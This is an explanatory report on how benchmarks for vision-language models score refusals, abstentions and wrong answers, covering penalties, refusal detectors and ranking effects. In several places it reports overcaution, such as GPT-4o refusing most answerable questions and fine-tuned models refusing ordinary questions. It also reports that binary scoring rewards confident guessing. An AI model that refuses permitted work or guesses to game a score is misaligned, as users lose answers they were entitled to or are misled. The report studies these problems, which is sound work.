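For ROUGE and BERTScore, recovery means scoring the phrase that answers the question instead of the whole reply. The sentence about the man's red jacket with a hood scored 0.14 on ROUGE-L against the reference "red". If an extractor returns only "red", ROUGE-L rises to 1 and BERTScore also reaches its maximum.

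This works only if the reference is equally short. In the umbrella example, the reference was a full sentence, and extraction can't improve the correct reply "a red umbrella", because it is already a bare phrase. The evaluator has to shorten the reference to "a red umbrella" too, once and for all models. The ROUGE-L scores then change as follows:

| Reply | Whole reply, full reference | Extracted phrase, short reference |
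|---|---|---|
| "a red umbrella" | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| "I can't identify the person in the image" | 0.53 | No phrase to score |
| "The person in the image is holding something, but I can't say what it is" | 0.54 | No phrase to score |
| "The person in the image is holding a blue kite" | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The correct reply now ranks first. The wrong one scores above 0 only because "a blue kite" and "a red umbrella" share the word "a", and code that removes articles would give it 0. The refusal and the abstention can no longer gain points by repeating words from the question, but the evaluator still has to decide whether to score them 0 or leave them out.

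Extraction also lets BERTScore score answers that the encoder's length limit would otherwise cut off. But it doesn't make BERTScore a reliable measure of whether two answers mean the same thing. The answers in the LAVE study were often just a word or a short phrase, and BERTScore still had the weakest correlation with human ratings. Rescaling may also be less reliable for short phrases, since its baseline comes from random pairs of sentences.

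Captions and other long descriptions have no single phrase to extract, so an extractor can at most remove text that isn't part of the description. From "I can't identify people, but two men are waiting at a bus stop", it could keep "two men are waiting at a bus stop". It should copy the model's words without rewriting them, because a smoother sentence could score higher on ROUGE or BERTScore without adding information. The evaluator should also run the extractor on every reply, not only on those with a disclaimer, or only the models that add disclaimers will have their text cleaned up.

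## The case for scoring a refusal as a third outcome

Even after recovery, some replies contain no answer, and the failure rule gives them the same zero as a wrong answer. Supporters of a third outcome object that, of the two, only a wrong answer can mislead someone. If a person photographs a medicine bottle and asks for the dose, a wrong number is worse than "I can't read the label". *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) is concerned with such uses, because people with impaired vision often cannot check an answer themselves. A benchmark rewards guessing if it gives both replies zero, because an invented number will sometimes be right.

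On this view, a wrong answer should score less than an abstention. If the image does not show enough to answer the question, an abstention is correct and should earn full marks.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − c(1 − p)

points if it gives that answer. This is more than the 0 points for abstaining only if

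p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty c | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

With no penalty for a wrong answer, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1/3, a random guess among four options adds nothing on average, but a model that can rule out one option still gains by guessing.

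*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that if every reply scores either 1 or 0 and all abstentions score 0, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model's confidence in its answer. Nine of the ten popular language model benchmarks it examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

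The incentive matters most when developers train a model on such scores. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training with rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right often makes models' confidence estimates less accurate and leads to more wrong answers on other kinds of question. It proposes having the model state a confidence with each answer, so that it can express doubt while still answering, and including in the reward a Brier score, based on the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

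*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a simpler change for existing benchmarks. The prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and that a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. This is the break-even rule solved for the penalty, so a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For a threshold of 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Stating the threshold in the prompt makes the comparison fairer. An undisclosed penalty favors cautious models if it is high and bold ones if it is low. When the threshold is stated, a model that judges its own confidence well can adapt and do best at every level. In VQA, all models would need the same wording, because a single added instruction can change how often a model refuses.

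### Effective reliability

Whitehead and colleagues built the penalty into a score for VQA, which they call effective reliability. For a question x and a penalty c, it is:

- Acc(x) if the model answers and Acc(x) is above 0
- −c if the model answers and Acc(x) is 0
- 0 if the model abstains

Acc is VQA accuracy, so an answer can earn partial credit. The final score is the average over all questions. Abstaining never earns points, so the score cannot exceed the VQA accuracy the model would get by answering every question. The two are equal if the model abstains on exactly the questions it would get completely wrong.

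The models in this study picked an answer from a fixed list and couldn't write "I don't know". Whitehead and colleagues therefore trained a second component, the selector, to estimate how good each answer was and withhold those below a cut-off. They chose the cut-off separately for each penalty, using questions outside the test set. The table shows the results, in percent, for CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of their four models, on about 106,000 questions:

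| Penalty c | Score if it always answers | Score with the selector | Coverage with the selector | Error on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7 | 55.5 | 79.1 | 18.2 |
| 10 | −153.3 | 25.9 | 39.6 | 5.4 |
| 100 | −2,162.8 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 0.6 |

CLIP-ViL's ordinary VQA accuracy was 70.0%, and it got no credit on about 22% of the questions. If it always answers, each additional point of penalty therefore lowers its score by about 22 percentage points. At a penalty of 10, a model that abstained on every question would score 0 and beat it. With the selector, CLIP-ViL's score stays positive at all three penalties, but at a penalty of 100 it answers only about one question in nine.

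High penalties also magnify scoring errors. Exact match marks the correct sentence about the man's red jacket with a hood as wrong, and at a penalty of 100 that one error cancels out 100 correct answers. Whitehead and colleagues read the answers marked wrong at that penalty and found that most really were wrong. Removing the unfair penalties did not change the ranking. But their models gave short answers from a list, so the check is weak evidence about current models that write whole sentences. Evaluators who penalise wrong answers from those models have even more reason to run a recovery step first.

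### Three grades instead of two

*VisualSimpleQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses three grades without a penalty. It has 500 factual questions about images, such as the year a brand on a billboard made a certain announcement. DeepSeek-V3 grades each reply as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A human check of 100 grades found that 94 were right. The benchmark reports the share of each grade and the accuracy among attempted questions. That accuracy is the exclusion-rule score, so it depends on which questions a model attempts.

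Two of the 15 models show what the additional grade reveals. The hard questions are a subset of 129 that the benchmark's own difficulty measure picks out:

| Result (%) | GPT-4o, all questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all questions | GPT-4o, hard questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.6 | 61.4 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Incorrect | 29.4 | 26.0 | 55.0 | 38.0 |
| Refusal | 3.0 | 12.6 | 7.8 | 24.8 |
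| Correct among attempted | 69.7 | 70.3 | 40.3 | 49.5 |

On the hard questions, both models gave 48 correct answers, so they tie under the failure rule. But GPT-4o gave 71 wrong answers and Claude gave 49, because Claude refused 32 questions and GPT-4o refused 10. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer is even slightly worse than a refusal should prefer Claude's results here.

On the full set, the models' ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. GPT-4o gave 31 more correct answers than Claude and 17 more wrong ones, so Claude scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 31/17, or about 1.8. Claude's accuracy on attempted questions is 0.6 points higher, but that gap is too small to mean much when the judge gets about 6% of grades wrong.

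### Questions that a model should decline

The argument for a third outcome is stronger when no correct answer exists. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, took multiple-choice questions from MMBench, an established benchmark, and made them unsolvable in three ways:

- They removed the correct option (820 questions).
- They swapped in the options of an unrelated question (919 questions).
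- They paired the question with an unrelated image (356 questions).

Miyai and colleagues' main measure, dual accuracy, gives credit only if the model answers the original question correctly and also declines the unsolvable version. A model that always declines or always picks an option scores zero. They also repeat each question with the options in rotated order, and the model has to succeed every time.

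Free-text replies can also be marked correct, and GPT-4o mini helps identify them. When Miyai and colleagues have removed the correct option, a reply counts as correct if it resembles "none of the above" or "I cannot answer", or if it names the removed answer. Accepting the removed answer makes sense because the model has evidently not chosen one of the wrong options.

Ordinary accuracy did not predict these results well. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open model, scored 86.0% on the original questions behind the missing-option set, slightly more than GPT-4o's 83.2%. When the models had no hint that they could decline, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's dual accuracy was 4.5% and GPT-4o's was 45.6%. Adding "None of the above" to the options raised these figures to 29.4% and 57.8%. Much of the problem therefore lay in how the models understood the task, but even with that option, neither model came near its ordinary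 accuracy.

In *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues test open-ended questions on a larger scale. They had models write questions about 2,334 images and kept 12,158 that cannot be answered from the image because they need outside context, rest on a false premise, are subjective or are too vague. The 28 models they tested refused only 21.3% of the questions on average, with rates from 7.4% for QVQ-72B to 55.3% for Llama 3.2 90B.

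These rates probably understate how often models decline unanswerable questions in general, because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer, and then tested some of the same models. A refusal may also not always be the best reply. Almost a third of the questions are subjective or philosophical, such as whether a photo of elephants evokes a sense that all living beings are connected, and many people would be happy with a thoughtful opinion.

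A more serious limitation is that the refusal rate does not penalize needless refusals, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of honest refusals, its refusal rate rose from 28.9% to 98.9%. But the rating of its stated reasons fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10, where 3 or less means that the model gave no explanation. The refusal rate alone could not show whether the model had simply stopped answering ordinary questions, but its accuracy on MMMU fell by only one point, so it had not.

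Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) also measured the opposite error in *RefusalBench*. They altered questions about text passages, some mildly enough that a good model should still answer and others so badly that it should refuse. On single passages, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. A benchmark that rewards refusals therefore needs answerable questions too, ideally ones that resemble the unanswerable ones.

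### Questions that need both an answer and a refusal

Sometimes a model should answer one part of a question and decline the rest. Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Knowing What Not to Answer*, built 1,500 test cases around five reasons not to comply: a false premise, a detail that the photo doesn't show clearly, a fact that no photo could establish, a task the model cannot perform, and a harmful request. Each case has a version with only the problematic request and a compound version that adds an answerable one. One compound question asks for the shape of a spice jar and the brand on its label, which is illegible. A good reply gives the jar's shape and explains that the label is unreadable.

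For compound questions, the judge gives credit only if the model handles both parts properly. The table shows the average shares of replies that passed:

| Model | Problematic request alone | Compound question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, told when to correct, express doubt or refuse | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with human raters on 94.8% of decisions, so grading errors can explain little of these low scores. The large gain from instructions suggests that Qwen could often detect the problem but answered anyway.

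Training made some smaller models too cautious. When Kim and colleagues trained InternVL3-2B mainly on compound questions, with no fully answerable examples, its accuracy on fully answerable questions fell from 0.77 to 0.38. Adding answerable examples and another round of training raised it to 0.70.

Compound questions are hard to score with only three grades per reply. "The jar is short and round, but I can't read the label" answers one part of a question and declines the other. The evaluator has to grade the parts separately or, like Kim and colleagues, decide what a complete reply should contain.

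### When the reference is "unanswerable"

Some VQA datasets already include questions without an answer. Whitehead and colleagues note that VizWiz, a collection of questions from blind people, labels them as unanswerable. Suppose the reference is "unanswerable" and the model replies "I can't tell from this photo". The reply is right, but exact match gives it 0 because no normalisation step turns it into "unanswerable". ROUGE-L also gives it 0 because the two texts have no word in common. If the evaluator penalises wrong answers without first checking for abstentions, the correct reply scores −c.

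The evaluator can instruct every model to write "unanswerable" in such cases, but a refusal in any other wording still scores zero. The code can instead convert refusals to the reference label before comparing them. *MathDoc*, the benchmark on transcribing noisy exam papers, does this. Where annotators judged a question illegible, the reference is a label such as "[Unrecognizable]", and an empty output, the label itself or a stated reason for not transcribing the question all count as a match.

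Scoring an omitted question the same as an explicit refusal has a drawback, because a model may leave out an illegible question without noticing anything wrong. MathDoc therefore recorded the two separately in a follow-up test with 110 illegible questions. Qwen3-VL-8B explicitly refused only two questions (1.8%) when it saw the full page, and the same number when it saw each question cropped out on its own.

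*MathDoc* scores refusals separately from the text of legible questions, using two measures. Precision is the share of the model's refusals that were justified, and recall is the share of illegible questions that it refused. On the multiple-choice questions, the results for two models were:

| Model | Text similarity | Refusal precision | Refusal recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
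| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.14 |

Qwen transcribed legible questions slightly better than Gemini, but it refused only about one in seven illegible questions, while Gemini refused half. A single average of text similarity would hide this difference. Precision also shows when a model refuses too often, which a refusal rate alone does not, because a model that refused everything would have perfect recall but low precision.

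### Who sets the penalty?

Critics object that the penalty for wrong answers is a value judgement and doesn't belong in a measurement. Getting the colour of a jacket wrong in a casual question does little harm, while a wrong dose could kill someone, and benchmark designers cannot know how people will use the model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concedes that a penalty based on real harm would be impractical because it would depend on the problem, the application and the users.

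The paper responds that a test can be fair even with an arbitrary threshold, as long as the model is told what it is. That works for new evaluations but not for stored replies from models that were never told about a penalty. Applying a penalty afterwards measures how well a model's usual level of caution happens to match the evaluator's preference.

Supporters can also point out that a penalty of zero is itself a value judgement. It implies that a wrong answer does no more harm than an abstention, which few people would accept for a medicine label. An evaluator who does not want to defend a single penalty can report results for several, as Whitehead and colleagues do, or give the penalty at which two models swap ranks. For GPT-4o and Claude on *VisualSimpleQA*, that penalty is 1.8, and readers can decide whether their application calls for a higher or lower one. Readers can calculate this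 figure for any pair of models if the benchmark publishes the shares of correct, wrong and missing answers.

### Refusals that express no doubt

A model may refuse on policy grounds to answer a question it could answer correctly, such as who is in a photograph. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 handled 95% of the harmful requests correctly but only 34% of the questions about facts that no photo could establish. A high rate of policy refusals is therefore not evidence that a model can identify the questions it can't answer.

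The case for a third grade is weaker when the grade is supposed to measure self-knowledge. The judge in *VisualSimpleQA* labels a reply as a refusal whenever the model states that it cannot answer, whatever the reason, so some of Claude's additional refusals may have had nothing to do with doubt.

The argument from harm is less affected, since a policy refusal does not mislead the user about the image either. It supports scoring both kinds of reply 0 when a specific answer exists. When the right response is to decline, however, the evaluator can require the right reason. Muhamed and colleagues ask models for a code that identifies the flaw, such as missing or contradictory information, and accept a refusal only if the code is correct. By the same standard, "I can't identify people" would earn no credit when the problem is that the photo is too dark to show a jacket's colour.

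Malformed answers are harder to score. If every non-answer gets 0 and wrong answers get −c, a model that rambles scores better than one that makes a clear mistake, and developers have less reason to fix the rambling. An evaluator could give 0 only to replies that decline and count rambling ones as wrong. A provider block would then need its own rule, because the user gets no misleading text but the model itself did not decline.

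### ROUGE and BERTScore

A third outcome fits poorly into an average of ROUGE or BERTScore. Effective reliability penalises an answer only if its accuracy is exactly 0. A clearly wrong answer usually gets 0 under VQA accuracy, but the wrong sentence about the blue kite gets 0.80 under ROUGE-L, so it would escape the penalty and score higher than an abstention.

Giving abstentions a higher score would not fix this. To discourage guessing, an abstention would have to score above a wrong answer and below a correct one. In the umbrella example, the wrong answer outscores the correct reply "a red umbrella", so no such score exists. BERTScore has a similar problem. Before rescaling, even unrelated sentences score far above 0, so a penalty at exactly 0 would almost never apply. After rescaling, an abstention scored 0 would still rank below a wrong answer that copies the reference's wording.

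Supporters can respond that the third outcome doesn't have to enter the average. A judge can first sort the replies into correct answers, wrong answers and non-answers, and the evaluator can apply any penalty to those grades. ROUGE-L and BERTScore then cover only the answered questions, and the evaluator reports coverage beside them. For a model that answers 80 of 100 questions and averages 0.46 on those, the result would be "ROUGE-L 0.46 at 80% coverage". As with any exclusion, two models may have answered different questions, but the grades still show how often each one was wrong.

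## Whether refusals can be told apart from other failures

Any rule that treats refusals, abstentions and malformed answers differently needs code that sorts them, and the code's mistakes end up in the model's score. How much sorting the code has to do depends on the rule and the metric:

| Rule and metric | What the code has to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Failure rule, exact match | Nothing, since a refusal in words scores 0 anyway |
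| Failure rule, ROUGE or BERTScore | Answers and non-answers |
| Exclusion rule, any metric | Answers and non-answers, and also policy refusals and abstentions if only policy refusals drop out |
| Recovery | Replies that state an answer and replies that do not |
| Third outcome | Wrong answers, refusals and rambling replies |

### What a missed refusal costs

Suppose a model refuses 200 of 1,000 questions in words and gets 560 of the other 800 right. Its answers average 0.88 on raw BERTScore, close to the baseline that Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, estimated for replies that did answer. Assume that each refusal would score 0.83, the average for random sentences. If the detector misses 10% of the refusals, the code scores 20 of them as if they were answers:

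| Score | All refusals detected | 20 refusals missed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, refusals count as 0 | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| Exact match, refusals excluded | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Raw BERTScore, refusals count as 0 | 0.704 | 0.721 |
| Raw BERTScore, refusals excluded | 0.880 | 0.879 |
| Rescaled BERTScore, refusals count as 0 | 0.235 | 0.235 |

Under the failure rule, each missed refusal scores 0.83 on raw BERTScore instead of 0, so the mean rises by 20 × 0.83 / 1,000, or about 0.017. That is more than the gap between the best and worst of the four models that Krishnappa and colleagues compared. Exact match doesn't change, because a refusal matches no reference. Under the exclusion rule, exact match falls because the missed refusals stay in the denominator as wrong answers.

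Entering the zeros after rescaling removes the error in this example, because a raw score of 0.83 rescales to about 0.

When refusals are scored as zero, those the detector misses raise a model's mean score by the refusal rate, times the share of refusals missed, times the average score of the missed refusals. The same detector therefore raises the mean more for a model that refuses often than for one that rarely refuses.

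### Refusal codes

Some providers return codes that let an evaluator identify many of their blocks, even when there is no text to classify. The evaluator still needs another method to identify refusals that the model writes out, and an open model run on the evaluator's own computer has no provider to return a code.

### Keyword lists

The simplest way to detect refusals expressed in words is to search for typical phrases. Haq and Saldías used 13 of them, including "I cannot", "As an AI" and "please provide", which they chose after looking at 250 sample prompts. They had two models complete sentence fragments from Wikipedia, and varied whether the user stated an identity or wrote in a dialect. Both models can process images, but this test was text-only. The list flagged 1,743 of 13,206 replies from Gemma 3 12B and none from Qwen3-VL 8B.

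Two people checked the list by reading 504 replies, 168 of which it had flagged as refusals. Both agreed with every flag, so its precision (the share of flagged replies that are refusals) was 1.00. Among the 336 unflagged replies, one reader found three refusals and the other found two, so recall (the share of refusals that the list flags) averaged 0.985. The readers agreed with each other on 99.8% of replies.

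The recall figure is too high for the full dataset because a third of the audited replies were flagged, compared with about 7% of all replies. Two or three misses in 336 correspond to roughly 150 to 220 in the 24,669 unflagged replies, which would put recall at about 0.9. This estimate is rough because it rests on so few misses, but it suggests that even a carefully chosen list could realistically miss 10% of refusals.

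The audit also provides little evidence about policy refusals. Haq and Saldías counted any failure to complete the sentence as a refusal. Of the 1,743 flagged replies, only 38 were explicit refusals, and the other 1,705 were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. If the audited sample had the same mix, it contained about four explicit refusals.

A list of refusal phrases that works for one model can fail on another. In *VisionTrap*, Saadat and colleagues also gave the open model PaliGemma 500 unanswerable questions about surreal images. Its two most common responses were "Sorry, as a base VLM I am not trained to answer this question" (245 times) and "The answer is uncertain" (138 times). Neither contains any of the 13 phrases. Adding two phrases would fix this, but the evaluator has to read some of each model's replies to know which to add.

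Keyword lists can also flag correct answers. A case-insensitive search for "I can't" would flag "I Can't Believe It's Not Butter!" even when that is the correct brand. A search for "please provide" would flag "Please provide exact change" even when the question asks what a sign says and those are its words. This is a particular risk in VQA, where many questions ask the model to read text.

Another approach is to give the model a marker for abstention, so that the code doesn't have to interpret the model's wording. The marker is unambiguous only if it can't also be an answer. Saadat and colleagues told models to return "5" if they thought a question had no certain answer, which works when the options are numbered 1 to 4. But they also used "5" on 1,000 ordinary VQA questions without options, where a model that counts five birds and writes "5" would appear to abstain.

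### Trained classifiers and judges

A classifier trained on labelled examples can recognise refusals whose wording nobody put on a list. WildGuard, an open moderation model, detects refusals as well as harmful content. Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether their two trained models had begun to refuse harmless requests that look harmful. They used GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model, as the judge and WildGuard to check it. GPT-5 mini classified 4% and 5% of the two models' replies as refusals. WildGuard's classifications of the same replies showed the same overall pattern of low refusal rates.

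This supports the conclusion that the models seldom refused, but it is weak evidence that the two detectors agree on which replies are refusals. If each flagged 5% of replies, with no overlap, their refusal rates would be identical and they would still agree on 90% of replies. An evaluator who wants to remove refusals from an average needs the detectors to agree on which replies to remove.

For their main benchmark, Kim and colleagues did check individual decisions. GPT-5 mini saw the image, the question and the reply, and people who could not see its verdicts judged 640 of the same outputs:

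| Decision | Agreement with people | Agreement with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reply handle a single problematic request properly? | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| Did it handle each part of a compound question properly? | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Was the answerable part factually correct? | 97.0% | 96.5% |

When GPT-5 mini disagreed with the human raters, it was usually stricter. The results are encouraging, particularly since they come from questions about images. But the verdicts were only pass or fail, and a failed reply could contain an invented detail or a needless refusal, so the table does not show how well the judge tells one kind of failure from another.

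Finer distinctions may be harder to judge. During training, the judge chose among three rewards, with a lower one for replies that declined properly but got a fact wrong. On this task, GPT-5 mini gave the same reward as Gemini 2.5 Flash in 85.2% of cases and as Claude Haiku 4.5 in 90.1%. In the audit of eight graders, a judge matched human labels on 127 of 130 replies, but most of those concerned a yes/no choice.

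### How generously judges score refusals

Some evaluators ask a judge for one score that covers refusals too, instead of sorting refusals out first. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026), a text-only study without human labels, tested how consistently judges do this. Models predicted how 14 autobiographers had behaved in situations from withheld parts of their books. Five judges scored each prediction from 1 to 5, where 1 meant "Refuses or off-base" and 2 meant a wrong prediction.

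A phrase search found 192 refusals in one group of replies. According to the rubric they should all have scored 1, but 9.4% averaged 2 or more across the five judges, and 3.1% averaged 3 or more. The judges also differed in how generous they were:

| Judge | Average score for refusals |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.29 |
| GPT-4o | 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.41 |

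For a model that refuses 20% of questions, switching from the strictest judge to the most lenient would add about 0.05 points to its average on the five-point scale. This effect is small but varies by model. In a broader search, 14.3% of the refusals by Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2 or more, compared with 26.3% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gulaya explains that Sonnet tends to offer plausible background before declining, and that the judges give credit for that background.

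But some of the high scores may be correct, because the phrase search could have flagged hedged predictions as refusals. A good prediction deserves more than a 1 even if the model adds that it is unsure. One reply with such a caveat scored 4. The figures therefore reflect both lenient judging and detection errors, and only human labels could separate the two.

An evaluator can avoid much of this by having the judge only categorize each reply, then assigning the score in code. Every reply that the judge labels a refusal then gets the same score, however much background it contains. The judge can still mislabel replies, but people can check a label more easily than the difference between a 1 and a 2.

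### Replies that fit more than one category

Some replies are hard to classify even for a careful reader, and the evaluator has to decide in advance how to treat them.

Some refusals also give the answer, such as "I can't identify the man, but his jacket is red". If the question was about the jacket, a keyword list would flag this correct answer as a refusal. Searching for an answer before searching for refusal phrases fixes this, but it would count "I can't tell whether the jacket is red" as an answer because that also contains a colour. A judge that copies out the words that state the answer can distinguish the two.

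In a less clear-cut, real example from Kim and colleagues, the user asked a model to describe a barber's tool, explain what it does and shave the client. The model described the straight razor, then wrote that it could not perform the shave "or provide step-by-step guidance". It was right to decline the shave but could have given the guidance in words, so no single label fits the whole reply.

A hedge that names two options causes the opposite problem. A keyword list misses "It could be red or brown" because it contains no typical refusal phrase. Against the reference "red", it scores 2/7 = 0.29 on ROUGE-L, twice as much as the correct sentence about the red jacket with a hood. Counting two incompatible answers as no answer removes that credit, but the evaluator should adopt this rule before seeing which models hedge most.

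"It is not possible to determine from the image" is easy to recognise as an abstention but hard to score when the reference answer is "yes". *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) describes such a case from the VQAv2 dataset. The question was "Are the boats seaworthy?" and the reference answer was "yes". Qwen2.5-VL-7B replied that it could not definitively determine this from the image alone, while the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M replied that the boats were not seaworthy.

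Erol puts both replies in the category for answers that identify the right object but get an attribute wrong. The scheme has no category for abstention. If the reference answer is right, only the smaller model made a false claim. But the reference looks like a guess, because a photograph rarely shows whether a boat is seaworthy. Even with a perfect refusal detector, someone would have to look at the image and decide whether the question has an answer before deciding whether the abstention deserves credit.

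Scoring code can also mistake a refusal for a correct answer. Erol counts a VQAv2 reply as correct if the reference occurs anywhere inside it, even as part of a longer word. If the reference had been "no", the abstention would have passed, because "not" contains "no". One of the study's negation tests similarly accepts any reply with "no" in the first 20 characters, which includes every reply that begins "I cannot". Matching whole words would prevent both errors.

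An empty reply contains no text that a classifier could use to tell a refusal from another failure. In *VisionTrap*, GPT-4o produced no output for 39 of the 1,500 questions with answer options. Saadat and colleagues call these silent failures but don't report what caused them or how they scored them. Abstaining was the right response to every question, so if silence counts as an implicit refusal, as it does in *MathDoc*, GPT-4o got all 39 right, but if a server error caused the empty replies, the evaluator should have sent the questions again.

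GPT-4o abstained on about 59.8% of these questions, assuming the three image categories are equal in size. If that figure counts the 39 silent replies as failures to abstain, counting them as abstentions would raise it to 62.4%, and excluding them would raise it to 61.4%. If it already counts them as abstentions, counting them as failures would lower it to 57.2%. GPT-4o leads in every case, since the next-best model abstained on only about 25%, but 39 replies could reverse a closer result.

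## Whether the rule changes which model comes out ahead

The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher if one leaves more questions unanswered but does better on those it answers. The closer their scores on answered questions, the fewer extra refusals it takes to reverse the order.

### The condition for a reversal

Let k be a model's coverage and m its average score on the questions it answered. The exclusion rule ranks model B above model A if

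m_B > m_A

The failure rule multiplies each average by coverage, so B comes first only if

k_B × m_B > k_A × m_A, which is the same as m_B / m_A > k_A / k_B

The rules disagree when B has the higher average but A's advantage in coverage is proportionally larger. If A answers every question, k_A is 1, and B stays ahead under the failure rule as long as it refuses less than 1 − m_A/m_B of the questions:

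| A's score | B's score on answered questions | B stays ahead if it refuses less than |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 3.2% |
| 60% | 61% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 70% | 14.3% |
| 60% | 80% | 25.0% |
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |

Fewer refusals are needed to erase a one-point lead when models score around 90% than when they score around 30%, because the lead is a smaller share of the score. On an old benchmark where every strong model scores about 90%, a refusal rate just above 1% can change the ranking.

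Most other rules fit one formula, in which t is the average score that a rule gives to a model's non-answers:

score = k × m + (1 − k) × t

The failure rule sets t to 0, as-is scoring sets it to whatever the metric gives the text, and a random fallback sets it to the chance of guessing correctly. Excluding refusals has the same effect as setting t to m, the model's average on the other questions, so a refusal gets a higher score when the model does well on those questions. Recovery changes k and m instead of t.

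### An example with two models

This example uses invented numbers. Model A answers all 100 questions in a benchmark, while model B refuses 20 of them in words. B's answers are better on average:

- Exact match is 0.70 for B and 0.60 for A.
- ROUGE-L against one-word references is 0.72 for B and 0.62 for A.
- Raw BERTScore is 0.94 for B and 0.92 for A.

B's refusals score 0 on exact match and ROUGE-L, and 0.84 on raw BERTScore. For rescaled BERTScore, b is 0.83 and the evaluator enters any zeros after rescaling. The results are:

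| Metric | A | B, refusals scored as is | B, refusals count as 0 | B, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.72 |
| Raw BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.752 | 0.94 |
| Rescaled BERTScore | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.518 | 0.647 |

B ranks first on every metric under the exclusion rule, while A does under the failure rule. With as-is scoring, A leads on exact match and ROUGE-L and ties with B on BERTScore.

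On exact match, the models tie if t is 0.20, so B is better on the full set of questions if it would have got more than four of the 20 refused questions right. Replacing each refusal with a random guess among four options would get five right on average, which would put B ahead by 61 to 60. A penalty for wrong answers would also help B, which gave 24 of them to A's 40. B takes the lead once the penalty is more than a quarter of a point per wrong answer.

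The ROUGE-L result depends on the one-word references. With full-sentence references and the other averages unchanged, B would overtake A if its refusals averaged more than 0.22. The longer refusal in the umbrella example scored 0.35. With 20 refusals at that score, B would get 0.646, above A's 0.62.

Raw BERTScore hides refusals when the evaluator scores them as is. Both models score 0.92, although B refused a fifth of the questions. A model that refused every question would still score 0.84, only 0.08 below A. The ranking also depends on how the refusals are worded. If B's refusals averaged 0.83, B would score 0.918 and lose, but if they averaged 0.86 because they repeated more of the reference, B would score 0.924 and win.

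Scoring refusals as zero on the raw scale causes the opposite problem. Replacing one of B's answers with a refusal lowers the score for that question by 0.94, while differences in answer quality span a range of only about 0.17. B's lead on answered questions would disappear at a refusal rate of 2.1%, compared with 14.3% on exact match. The resulting score of 0.752 reflects how often B refused much more than how good its answers were.

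With zeros entered after rescaling, B's lead would last until it refused about 18% of questions, which is much closer to exact match.

With only 100 questions, chance could also explain the four-point gap on exact match. *Methodology*, by the model evaluation company Vals AI, estimates the standard error from the spread of scores on individual questions. For A's exact match, its formula gives about 0.05. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would fall to about 0.005, but B would still score 0.56 or 0.70 depending on the rule.

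### GPT-4V and Gemini on MME

In one comparison, refusals on a single type of question decided which model came first. *A Challenger to GPT-4V?* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-4V, Google's Gemini Pro and the open model Sphinx on MME, a benchmark with 14 subtasks. MME asks two yes/no questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". The score for a subtask is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images for which both answers are correct. The maximum is 200, and random guessing gets 50 + 25 = 75.

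GPT-4V refused to give information about real people and scored zero on celebrity recognition. The table shows the published totals and what happens without that subtask:

| Part of MME | Gemini Pro | GPT-4V | Sphinx |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 subtasks | 1933.4 | 1926.6 | 1870.2 |
| Celebrity recognition | 147.4 | 0.0 | 177.9 |
| The other 13 subtasks | 1786.0 | 1926.6 | 1692.3 |
| All 10 perception subtasks | 1496.8 | 1409.5 | 1560.1 |
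| Perception without celebrity recognition | 1349.4 | 1409.5 | 1382.2 |

Gemini leads GPT-4V by 6.8 points on the full benchmark, but removing the celebrity questions puts GPT-4V ahead by 140.6 points. On the perception subtasks, which test what a model recognises in an image, GPT-4V moves from last place to first.

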